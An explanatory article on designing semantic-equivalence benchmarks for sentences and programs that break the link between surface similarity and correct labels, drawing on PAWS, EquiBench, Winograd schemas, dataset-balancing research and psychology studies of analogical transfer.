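# Designing benchmarks that separate reasoning about meaning from surface pattern matching

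## Surface similarity, meaning and shortcuts

A semantic equivalence benchmark is a set of questions that each ask whether two sentences mean the same thing, or whether two programs do the same thing. Researchers give these benchmarks to language models because judging equivalence seems to require understanding both items. But items that mean the same thing usually look alike too, so a model can often score well by comparing their appearance. To measure understanding, a designer has to find or build pairs whose appearance doesn't help the model answer.

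*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a collection of sentence pairs that share almost all their words, contrasts "Flights from New York to Florida" with "Flights from Florida to New York". The two phrases contain the same six words but describe opposite trips. "Planes leaving NYC for the Sunshine State" shares no words with the first phrase but describes the same trips.

Programs behave the same way. This Python function adds up the whole numbers below n:

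```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

Change the plus sign to a minus sign and the function returns −6 instead of 6 when n is 4. (When n is 0 or 1 both versions return 0, so a careless check could miss the difference.) A programmer who remembers the formula for such sums could write this instead:

```python
def total(n):
    return n * (n - 1) // 2
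```

It has no loop and no running total, and it matches the plus version for every n from zero upwards.

Two items shown together in this way make a *pair*. The *label* is the correct answer that the benchmark's makers record for the pair. Here it is "equivalent" for the plus loop and the formula, and "inequivalent" for the plus loop and the minus loop. *Semantic equivalence* is sameness of meaning, which for programs means strictly that they give the same output for every valid input. If n is −3, the loop never runs and the function returns 0, while the formula returns 6. So the label depends on whether the benchmark counts negative numbers as valid inputs.

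There is no test as clear as that for sentences. The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MSRP), a widely used set of sentence pairs from the news, contains a pair in which one sentence has "more than half of the songs" and the other "half the songs". *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (Peng, Weir and Weeds, 2022) reports that the pair is labelled "paraphrase", although on a strict reading the two sentences differ in meaning.

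*Surface similarity* is how alike two items are in words, symbols or grammatical structure, regardless of meaning. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without using the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, the rule "answer 'equivalent' whenever the two items share most of their words" is a shortcut that gets all four comparisons above wrong. In *EquiBench*, a benchmark of program pairs, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that models "often rely on syntactic similarity" when they judge whether two programs do the same thing.

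### Measuring how alike two items look

The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity. Collect the distinct words or symbols (*tokens*) of each item into a set, then divide the number of tokens the sets share by the number of distinct tokens in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the opening examples, with each distinct word, name, number and punctuation mark counted once, it comes out like this:

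| Pair | Shared / all distinct tokens | Jaccard | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Florida; Florida to New York | 6 / 6 | 1.00 | No |
| New York to Florida; NYC for the Sunshine State | 0 / 13 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Plus loop; minus loop | 14 / 16 | 0.88 | No |
| Plus loop; formula | 7 / 20 | 0.35 | Yes |

Jaccard similarity ignores word order and how often each word occurs. Zhang and Baldridge's team used a similar measure, the cosine between two lists of word counts, which accounts for repetition but also ignores order, so it too gives the reversed flights a perfect score of 1.

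BLEU, a score devised for comparing a machine translation with a reference translation, does react to word order, but it drops when words move whether or not the move changes the meaning. It counts *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words. The usual version calculates the share of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs in one text that also occur in the other, combines the four shares by a geometric mean, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than its reference. Compared with "Flights from New York to Florida", the reversed "Flights from Florida to New York" matches on six of six single words, two of five two-word runs and none of the longer runs, so it scores zero. The harmless reordering "Flights to Florida from New York" also scores zero, because it matches on three of five two-word runs and one of four three-word runs but on no four-word run. Many implementations smooth the zero counts,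 which leaves both scores low instead of zero.

A similarity score for programs can compare their structure as well as their text. A parser turns source code into a *syntax tree*, whose branches are the program's loops, assignments and expressions. The score can then count the subtrees two programs share, or the edits that turn one tree into the other, ignoring spaces and comments. CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for code, adds a tree comparison of this kind and a comparison of how values pass between variables. Tree comparison is still a surface measure. The trees of the plus loop and the minus loop have the same shape and differ at a single node, while the formula's tree has no loop.

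Moss, a plagiarism detector that many universities run on programming homework, solves a different problem: finding look-alikes quickly among thousands of files. Its method, *winnowing*, works in four steps, which *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) lays out:

1. Strip comments, whitespace and other inessential characters from the program.
2. Cut what remains into overlapping runs of k characters.
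3. Turn each run into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same run.
4. Slide a window over w consecutive numbers and keep the smallest number in each window as a *fingerprint*.

Two programs with many fingerprints in common probably share code. If they share a stretch of at least w + k − 1 characters, they have w consecutive runs in common, so both have a window with identical numbers and keep the same minimum. Long copied passages therefore always share a fingerprint, although Moss stores only a fraction of the numbers. To search a large collection, Moss looks up a program's fingerprints in an index, skipping the most common ones and starting with the rarest. Changing a plus to a minus affects only the k runs that contain that character, so nearly all the fingerprints of a reasonably long program survive. This suits a plagiarism detector, since a student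 who changes one sign has still copied, but it would make Moss useless for judging whether two programs are equivalent.

### The four types of code clone

Software engineers who look for duplicated code call a copied or matching fragment a *code clone* and sort clones into four types. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) use this standard scale in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, which introduced SeqCoBench, a benchmark of pairs of Python programs. The examples below apply the scale to the plus loop.

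| Type | What may differ | Example edit to the plus loop | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments | Add a comment above the loop | Yes |
| 2 | Also names, constants and data types | Rename `s`, or start it at 1 | Yes for the new name, no for the new constant |
| 3 | Also statements, which may appear, vanish or change | Add an unused line, or turn plus into minus | Yes for the unused line, no for the minus |
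| 4 | Anything, provided the behaviour is the same | Replace the loop with the formula | Yes, by definition |

As the last column shows, types 1 to 3 describe text and only type 4 describes behaviour. Two programs that a tool correctly reports as a type 3 clone may therefore do different things, so a clone type can't replace a label for whether two programs behave the same. Maveli and colleagues make clones using only edits that preserve behaviour, so the type number shows how much the text has changed. They leave out type 1 because comments and layout don't affect what a program does.

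Type 4 also covers a wide range of program pairs. Maveli and colleagues include the conversion of a `for` loop into a `while` loop, which leaves most of the program unchanged. The type also includes two sorting programs built on unrelated algorithms, and a recursive Fibonacci program paired with an iterative one, an example from the early version of *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025). A model could recognise the converted loop from its shared lines and still fail to recognise that the Fibonacci programs are equivalent.

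### Why ordinary datasets tie looks to the label

The link between surface similarity and labels is an unintended result of how people collect sentence pairs. Two sentences picked at random almost never mean the same thing, so collectors have to search for candidate paraphrases, and the convenient way is to look for shared words or a shared source. MSRP's sentence pairs came from clustered news articles, where a classifier picked out likely pairs and people then judged them. TwitterURL, another paraphrase dataset, consists of tweets paired because they linked to the same news article. A word-based search is least likely to find paraphrases that share no words, like the example of planes leaving NYC.

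Inequivalent pairs tend to look too different. Some collectors draw them at random, so the two sentences or programs differ as much on the surface as in meaning. Others keep related but non-matching candidates, which still tend to share fewer words than true paraphrases do. Quora Question Pairs, a set of more than 400,000 pairs of questions from the site Quora, takes its negatives mainly from related questions. Zhang and Baldridge's team found only about 1,000 pairs in it that had the same words in a different order, and 80% of those were paraphrases, so a rule that ignores word order and labels them all paraphrases would be right 80% of the time.

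Peng and colleagues measured the link by computing the average Jaccard similarity of pairs under each label. In TwitterURL, paraphrases average 29.28% and non-paraphrases 7.73%. In MSRP, the figures are 55.95% and 42.60%. Because the MSRP gap is modest and the averages hide overlap between the two groups, a rule that counts shared words would make many mistakes there, though it would still beat guessing.

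A model trained on such data learns the link between word overlap and the paraphrase label. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, was trained on the Quora pairs and reached about 91.3% accuracy on held-out Quora pairs, but 32.2% on PAWS pairs drawn from Quora. In those PAWS pairs, paraphrases and non-paraphrases both have high word overlap. About 31% of them are paraphrases, so a system that always answered "paraphrase" would score about the same as BERT did.

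Program benchmarks can have the same problem. For their inequivalent pairs, Li and colleagues took CUDA programs, which run on graphics chips, from different source programs. One of the six ways Maveli and colleagues make an inequivalent pair is to match a program with another chosen at random. Random pairs are easy to make and their labels are nearly always right, but telling the two programs apart rarely requires close comparison.

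Benchmark designers have tried two ways to break the link between word overlap and paraphrase labels. PAWS collects sentence pairs with nearly the same words, only some of them paraphrases, while *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) seeks paraphrases that share as few words as possible. A benchmark can combine these approaches by including paraphrases and non-paraphrases at both high and low word overlap.

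### The Winograd schema challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test, was designed to prevent shortcuts by using pairs of nearly identical sentences. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it around 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He described it more fully with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the model example, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The other sentence in the pair replaces "feared" with "advocated".

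In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators. The system under test sees only one of the two sentences, chosen at random, and has to decide what the pronoun refers to.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that any clue outside the changed word appears in both twins and favours the same answer in both, so it must be wrong for one of them. For example, a system that always picks the nearest noun averages exactly 50%. Levesque's rules also tried to keep clues out of the changed word itself. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" breaks these rules, since pills cannot be pregnant. So does a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going fast,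 since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Both twins also had to sound natural, which made the schemas hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has fewer than 300 sentences.

Systems did poorly on the Winograd Schema Challenge for some years. Six entered its only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on sixty preliminary pronoun problems. Scores then rose quickly with large language models. One system reached 72.5% on the standard 273 sentences in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% by November. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, two of the test's designers, concluded that it was easy for people and easy to mark but had failed as a test of common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that the challenge would lead to clever techniques for this one kind of sentence without any advance in understanding.

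Part of the explanation lies in the sentences themselves. Of the 273, 37 can be solved from simple word associations. One asks whether a fallen tree or the roof it crashed through has to be "repaired", and people repair roofs. Pairing the sentence with a twin doesn't prevent this, because the clue is the word that changes between them. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for subtler cues by deleting both candidate nouns, which should make the question unanswerable. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they had trained on similar sentences, still got 60.7% right, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 89.7% on the intact sentences, but only 79.4% when it had to get both twins right to earn a point. The cues therefore inflated the scores but didn't account for most of the success. The test had also leaked into training text. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025),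 in *WinoWhat*, cite a finding that 58.2% of the Winograd sentences appear in RedPajama, a public collection of text for training language models.

WinoGrande, a successor from 2019, has about 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers and uses an automatic filter against such clues. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it, compared with 94% for people. Gevers and colleagues reworded its validation sentences so that the blank came last, and every model they tried did worse. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. The rewording also changed the scoring from the probability of the words after the blank to the probability of the answer itself, so the new wording may not account for the whole drop.

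Even with a cleaner set of sentences, a high score might not predict performance on other tasks. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, found that language models beat specialised pronoun-resolving systems on Winograd-style sentences but lost to them on certain pronouns from natural text, which people had thought easier. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 23 openly available models on WinoGrande, three other common-sense benchmarks and eight further tasks. The benchmark scores strongly and consistently predicted performance on only two of the eight tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether everyday events are physically possible. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters and came from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the strongest systems of 2026 could show a different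 pattern.

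## Crossing similarity with the correct answer

Winograd's twin sentences cancel out every clue that the two twins share. The makers of an equivalence benchmark can apply the same idea to whole pairs. They treat surface similarity and the label as two separate properties and collect pairs for all four combinations. In this table, one item of every pair is the plus loop, the short program that adds up the whole numbers below n:

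| | Equivalent | Inequivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar** | Plus loop; the same loop with `s` renamed (agreeing) | Plus loop; minus loop (conflicting) |
| **Dissimilar** | Plus loop; formula (conflicting) | Plus loop; a program that sorts a list (agreeing) |

Surface similarity points to the correct label in an *agreeing pair* and to the wrong label in a *conflicting pair*. Ordinary datasets consist mostly of agreeing pairs.

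### What a decoupled set requires

A test set is *decoupled* if surface similarity carries no information about the label. As a formula, for every level of similarity s:

P(equivalent | similarity = s) = P(equivalent)

So if half of all the pairs are equivalent, half of the very similar pairs and half of the very dissimilar pairs must be equivalent. Four cells of equal size meet this condition. Unequal cells also meet it if both rows have the same proportion of equivalent pairs, but if one label is more common, a model can gain by always giving that answer. On the PAWS pairs drawn from Quora, for example, always answering "not a paraphrase" scores about 69%. Using equal numbers of each label removes that advantage.

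Similarity is usually a number, so a designer has to check that it doesn't predict the label anywhere along the scale. Equal averages aren't enough. Suppose every equivalent pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, while half the inequivalent pairs score 0.6 and the other half 1.0. Both groups average 0.8, yet you could predict every label from the similarity score. A designer can detect this problem by sorting the pairs into narrow bands of similarity and counting the labels in each band.

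Peng and colleagues found that paraphrases in the Quora part of PAWS have an average Jaccard similarity of 95.24%, and non-paraphrases 96.79%. In the Wikipedia part, the averages are 84.50% and 84.99%. These gaps are much smaller than the 13-point gap in MSRP, the news corpus, which suggests that word overlap in PAWS is close to decoupled from the correct answer, though averages alone can't prove it. PAWS also fills only the top row of the table, because nearly all its pairs share most of their words. It can catch a model that mistakes shared words for shared meaning, but it can't show whether the model recognises a paraphrase in completely different words.

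### What a guesser scores

On a benchmark with 100 equivalent and 100 inequivalent pairs, a guesser that answers "equivalent" for every similar pair and "inequivalent" for every dissimilar one is right only when similarity agrees with the correct answer. Its score is therefore the share of pairs where the two agree. A guesser that reverses the rule scores the share where they conflict.

| Pairs that agree | Similar, equivalent | Similar, inequivalent | Dissimilar, equivalent | Dissimilar, inequivalent | Guesser | Reversed guesser |
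|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 80% |

Adding many conflicting pairs to a set that favours the guesser can simply reverse the link between similarity and the label. In the bottom row, similarity predicts the label exactly as well as in the top row, but in the opposite direction. Learning whether a pair is similar removes about 0.28 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about its label in both sets, and none in the set with equal cells.

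A model that has seen no examples like those in the inverted set would have no basis for reversing the rule. It could learn to do so from training examples built the same way or from a few solved examples in the prompt. Its developers could also unintentionally select for the reversed rule by keeping whichever version of the model scores best on the test.

Something like this happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. Its makers rearranged an existing dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between the training and test sets, to lower the scores of models that answered from the wording of the question alone. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that answer frequencies in the test set were roughly the inverse of those in the training set, and that many published methods exploited this. A method could raise its score by favouring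 answers that were rare in training, without getting any better at using the image.

### What a partly competent model scores

Real models are rarely pure guessers. Suppose a model judges meaning correctly on a share r of the pairs and follows similarity on the rest. It gets every agreeing pair right, by one route or the other, and it gets a conflicting pair right only when it judges the meaning. Its expected scores are:

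- 0.8 + 0.2r on the set with 80% agreeing pairs
- 0.5 + 0.5r on the set with equal cells
- r on the conflicting pairs alone

With r = 0.5, the scores are 90% on the first set, 75% on the set with equal cells and 50% on the conflicting pairs. The 90% looks like near-mastery, although the model understood only half the pairs. The agreeing pairs also shrink the differences between models' scores. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the three scores by 8, 20 and 40 points, respectively.

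That might seem to favour a test made of conflicting pairs only. The trouble is that the formula r holds only if the model really does follow similarity when it doesn't understand. It might toss a coin, or it might have picked up the reversed rule. The table shows the expected score of a model with r = 0.5 under each of these habits:

| Pairs that agree | Otherwise follows similarity | Otherwise tosses a coin | Otherwise reverses similarity |
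|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 0% (conflicting only) | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The score depends on r alone only in the row with equal cells. Any habit based purely on similarity scores 50% there, the same as tossing a coin, so r is twice the score minus one. A score of 75% means r = 0.5, whichever habit the model falls back on. Comparing the agreeing and conflicting halves of the set shows which habit it is. At that score, a model that follows similarity gets 100% of the agreeing pairs and 50% of the conflicting ones right, while a model that guesses at random gets 75% of both.

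The calculation assumes that the model understands the same share of pairs in every cell, which may not be true of real pairs. For example, matching the loop to the formula takes some algebra, while matching it to a renamed copy takes almost none. If the share differs between cells, the model's score on conflicting pairs reflects its understanding of those pairs only.

### Difficult and diagnostic

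A test is *diagnostic* if we expect clearly different results from a model that compares meanings and a model that compares surfaces. Such a test can be easy. Any adult can tell "Flights from New York to Florida" from "Flights from Florida to New York", but a model that compares only the words, ignoring their order, will call them equivalent. Comparing two unrelated programs of several thousand lines each is difficult but shows little about a model's method, because a model that understands code well might still fail by losing track in long files.

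Low scores alone are therefore hard to interpret. In one category of *EquiBench*, the benchmark of program pairs, Wei and colleagues deleted code from C programs, and in half the pairs the deletion changed what the program does. Nineteen models released between 2023 and 2025 averaged 49.0% accuracy. Random guessing would score about 50%, but so would a model that called every pair equivalent because the programs looked alike, or one that called every pair inequivalent because some code was missing. Length may also have lowered accuracy. These programs averaged 541 lines, and those in the category with the next lowest accuracy, 53.4%, averaged 437. In the other four categories, programs averaged 82 lines or fewer and accuracy ranged from 66.7% to 78.1%. The categories also differ in language and in how the pairs were made, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effects of those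 differences.

Wei and colleagues sorted program pairs by their similarity on Moss, a plagiarism detector. As similarity rose, accuracy rose on equivalent pairs and fell on inequivalent ones, as it would for a model that relies on surface similarity. The evidence isn't conclusive, because similar inequivalent pairs and dissimilar equivalent pairs may also be harder for a model that compares meanings. A single changed sign is easy to overlook, and two different algorithms are hard to match. But a model that guesses blindly when stuck should score no lower than about 50% on those pairs. Scores well below 50% on both kinds would point to similarity as the cause, since response bias, a preference for one answer, would lower accuracy on one kind and raise it on the other.

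Dataset makers often try directly to make questions hard. In *adversarial filtering*, they run an existing model on candidate questions and discard those it solves easily. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that early models scored 47% on HellaSWAG, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, and 79% on WinoGrande. Larger models reached 93% and 90%, usually within a year or two of a dataset's release. Filtering makes questions hard for the model used to filter them. It may also remove some shortcuts, but a low score at release is partly a result of the selection and doesn't show which ability the failing models lacked.

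### Competency problems

The condition for a decoupled set concerns one feature, surface similarity. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a broader condition for tests of language understanding, that no single feature of the input should give any information about the label. They mostly treat each word as a feature, so with two labels, each label should have a probability of 0.5 among the items that contain any given word. They call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*.

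Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are favourable, and a program for sorting reviews can sensibly use that fact. But the word also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a fluent reader reads the whole review before deciding. They argue that in a benchmark meant to test that kind of reading, "amazing" alone shouldn't predict the answer.

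To find features that break the condition, they use a standard test of proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of items with the feature, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature carries no information. In the set of 200 pairs where 80% agree, 100 pairs are similar and 80 of those are equivalent. With p₀ = 0.5, z = 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, far more than chance would produce. In the set with equal cells, z is 0. In the inverted set, z is −6 for "equivalent" and 6 for "inequivalent", so the test flags that set just as strongly.

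The value of z depends on the size of the set as well as the size of the imbalance. If 55% of the items that contain a word have the same label, z is 1 when there are 100 such items and 10 when there are 10,000. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With three labels, p₀ is one third. They tested about 28,000 words, so they divided the usual 1% error rate by 28,000, and z has to reach about 5 before a word counts as suspicious. A very large number of words still did, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near", which were each only slightly linked to a label but very frequent.

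Such weak links affect models. For each label in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave them one at a time to a model trained on the dataset. The high-z words raised the model's average confidence in the label by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the effect for "follows" was 2.2 points. Single words are unusual inputs, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model may rely on these words less when it sees whole sentences.

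They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose candidates with some feature are split evenly between two labels, and a collector discards a share q of those with the label that seems wrong. The other label then makes up 1 / (2 − q) of what remains. Among pairs that look alike, discarding a fifth of the inequivalent ones leaves 56% equivalent, and discarding three quarters gives the 80% in the worked example. These percentages don't depend on how many pairs the collector reviews, so a larger set has the same bias and only makes it easier to detect, both for the test and for a model in training.

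Designers often try to repair a biased set by making small edits to its items. Gardner and colleagues worked out that, if features and edits are independent of one another, the practical way to remove the bias is for edits to change the label about half the time. They checked this on two edited datasets. In BoolQ, which contains yes/no questions, about 43% of edits involving the typical word changed the label, and almost no words remained suspiciously correlated with a label. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were as skewed as the originals. The independence assumption is unrealistic for real sentences, so they offer the result as guidance. In a benchmark of pairs, edits that always change the meaning fill only the table's cell for similar, inequivalent pairs. Designers also need edits that preserve meaning to fill the cell for similar, equivalent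 pairs.

### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the argument of Gardner and colleagues and find that it is self-defeating. Their example starts with four two-word reviews, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the designer would have to balance pairs of words too, and then longer phrases for the same reason.

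Balancing every combination of input features against the answer destroys the task. Consider a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input predicts the result on its own, but together they determine it. To balance the combinations as well, a designer would have to include each one with both answers, which would leave nothing to learn. In an equivalence benchmark, that would mean labelling the same pair both "equivalent" and "inequivalent". Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps the task. They doubt that it would be worth finding, because some correlations between features and answers are useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume so.

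Schwartz and Stanovsky are writing about training data, and they still recommend building large test sets. A test doesn't have to teach the model anything, so a designer can remove a useful link from it without harming the model. But the other half of their argument does apply to tests. Designers can only balance the features they think of, and a test set that breaks the link between the correct answer and one measure of similarity may still link the answer to another.

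Suppose a designer fills the two similar cells of a sentence benchmark by swapping two names to make inequivalent pairs and moving a date from the end of the sentence to the front to make equivalent ones. Both edits keep exactly the same words, so every pair has a word-level Jaccard similarity of 1. A model can get all the similar pairs right without considering meaning, by answering "equivalent" whenever just one of the two sentences opens with a date. If it guesses on the dissimilar pairs, it scores 75% overall, the same as a model that understands half the pairs and guesses on the rest. A measure that reacts to word order, such as BLEU, might reveal the problem. Peng and colleagues measured PAWS only with single-word Jaccard similarity, so their figures can't rule out a similar problem there.

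Designers can't rule out every shortcut, but they can rule out simple ones. To check for these, they can compute several measures for each pair, such as word overlap, word order, syntax-tree similarity and difference in length, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from all of them together. If the classifier scores above 50% on pairs it hasn't seen, surface features still predict the label. The classifier needs all the measures at once because features that don't predict the label individually can still predict it in combination, as *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out.

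The same paper separates two conditions that are easy to confuse. A feature is uninformative if knowing it doesn't change the odds of each label in the dataset. A model is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature doesn't change the model's answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) also argues that neither condition implies the other, and adds that the correct label often does depend on features that researchers call spurious. For example, the word "not" is a poor predictor on its own, but a model that ignored it would misread sentences containing it.

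A decoupled set meets the condition on informativeness, but its total score won't show whether a model changes its answer when someone renames the variables in a program. Testing for that requires several versions of the same pair that look different but mean the same thing.

### The precedent in psychology

Psychologists crossed surface similarity with underlying structure decades before the makers of language benchmarks did, to study when people who have solved one problem use its solution on another. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, used a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, so the solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10% of people find this solution without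 help.

Their volunteers first read a story about repairing the filament inside a sealed lightbulb with several beams at once. The story came in four versions. The beams were either lasers, which resemble X-rays, or ultrasound, which resembles them less. The reason for using several beams was either that one strong beam would break the glass, which matches the doctor's problem, or that no machine was strong enough, which doesn't. Afterwards the volunteers tackled the tumour puzzle, and later they got a hint to use the story. The table shows how many found the solution:

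| Version of the story | Surface | Structure | Before the hint | Including after the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | Similar | Similar | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | Dissimilar | Similar | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, weak machines | Similar | Dissimilar | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | Dissimilar | Dissimilar | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, both kinds of similarity helped. The laser stories averaged 51% against 26% for the ultrasound stories, and stories with the matching reason averaged 54% against 23%. Once people knew that the story was relevant, the type of beam made almost no difference (68% against 64%), but the reason still mattered (78% against 54%). If Holyoak and Koh had tested only the top and bottom versions, they couldn't have told the two effects apart. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the stories all came from one puzzle.

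A benchmark shows the model both items, so the closest comparison is with people after the hint, when they no longer had to think of the story themselves. The comparison is loose because the volunteers were using the story to solve a puzzle, and nobody asked them whether the story and the puzzle were equivalent.

Other experiments concentrated on what would now be called conflicting pairs. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) describes a 1988 study in which Laura Novick gave novice and expert mathematicians problems to study and then a new one to solve. Some of the earlier problems looked like the new one but had a different structure, and others had the same structure but looked different. Both groups often thought first of the look-alikes, but the experts were quicker to reject them. Brian Ross found something similar in 1984 when he taught people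 principles of probability through short stories. Compared with a new story line, a familiar one made a test problem easier if people had learned it with the right principle, and harder if they had learned it with the wrong one. Gentner and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that people recall past cases mostly by surface similarity but judge how sound a comparison is by shared structure.

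Earlier researchers found that people who read about a stolen bicycle recall another stolen vehicle more readily than a stolen password, and concluded that surface similarity drives memory. Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026) object in *Bridging the “retrieval gap”* that the stolen vehicle matches the bicycle in both surface and structure, so the result can't show which similarity prompted the memory. The four cells are meant to prevent this confusion. Raynal and colleagues asked people to read short anecdotes and report any memories that came to mind. When the anecdotes were typical, such as pretending to like a sweater, memories that matched in both ways were the most common. When they were unusual, such as pretending to like a pen for university, few memories could match in both ways, and people recalled events with the same structure more often than events that matched only on the surface.

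## Building pairs from sentences and word problems

PAWS, the collection that contains the reversed flights, fills only the two cells of the four-cell table where the sentences have similar wording. Swapping words in a sentence usually changes its meaning, while translating it into another language and back usually keeps it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used both methods and had people judge the results.

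### How PAWS was made

The swapping program took sentences from Quora and Wikipedia and worked in four steps:

1. Tag each word with its part of speech, and mark the names of people, places and organisations.
2. Turn the tags into a template. The template for "Flights from New York to Florida" has two slots that only a place can fill.
3. Fill the template from left to right with the sentence's own words. New York and Florida can trade places, but no word can enter or leave the sentence.
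4. Rate how natural each result sounds with a language model, and keep the best one (other than the original) if it rates nearly as high as the original.

Only about 3% of candidates remained after these steps. Zhang's team also threw out 99% of the swaps that only turned "A and B" into "B and A".

For the second method, one system translated a sentence into five German versions, and another translated each of those into five English versions. The researchers kept the English versions whose word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with those of the original. They also favoured versions that changed the word order, such as from "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" to "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia".

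Annotators then repaired or rejected clumsy swaps. They accepted or fixed 88% of all swaps from Quora and 95% of those from Wikipedia. Five people judged whether each remaining pair was a paraphrase, and a pair stayed in the main set only if at least four agreed. One pair that failed consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries reversed. Three of the five raters said the questions had different meanings, although "different from" means the same in either order.

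According to the judgements, 67% of the swaps on Quora and 88% on Wikipedia changed the meaning, while 95% of the back-translations kept it. If the two were simply mixed, a model could guess the label by recognising the method. For Wikipedia sentences, the researchers therefore also paired the swapped version of a sentence with the back-translation of the same sentence. If exactly one of the two had changed the meaning, they labelled the new pair a non-paraphrase. If neither had, they labelled it a paraphrase, and if both had, they left it out because its label was unknown. As a result, back-translated sentences appear under both labels. The translation systems handled Quora questions badly, so the Quora part of the dataset has only swaps.

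The finished collection has 108,463 pairs. The Quora part has 12,665 pairs, 31.3% of them paraphrases, and the Wikipedia part has 65,401 pairs, 44.2% of them paraphrases. The other 30,397 are extra swaps for training, and 90% of them are non-paraphrases.

Peng and colleagues measured single-word overlap, which can't show whether word order reveals the labels in PAWS. BLEU can, and *Beyond BLEU* (2026) tests it on PAWS-X, a version of PAWS in seven languages. The test measures how often a paraphrase scores higher than a non-paraphrase, so an uninformative measure would reach 50%. BLEU reached 70.5% in English and 61.1% on average, so a model could do somewhat better than chance on the English pairs just by comparing word order. A method based on answering questions about the sentences reached 87.5% in English.

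### Scores on PAWS, then and now

All six models that Zhang's team trained on ordinary Quora pairs in 2019, including BERT, scored above 83% on held-out Quora pairs but below 40% on the Quora part of PAWS. When the team added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT rose from 33.5% to 85.0% on that part without losing any accuracy on ordinary pairs. A model that looked mainly at which words occurred rose only from 29% to 30%. That model scored 55.8% on the Wikipedia part, about what a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

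The jump to 85% shows that BERT could use word order once its training data rewarded it. Some of what a model learned was specific to the source of the sentences, though. A smaller model called DIIN, trained on PAWS pairs from Quora, scored 70.5% on Wikipedia pairs, compared with 92.9% for the same model trained on Wikipedia pairs and 46.0% with no PAWS training. (These are areas under a precision-recall curve, which don't depend on where a model sets its threshold for "paraphrase".)

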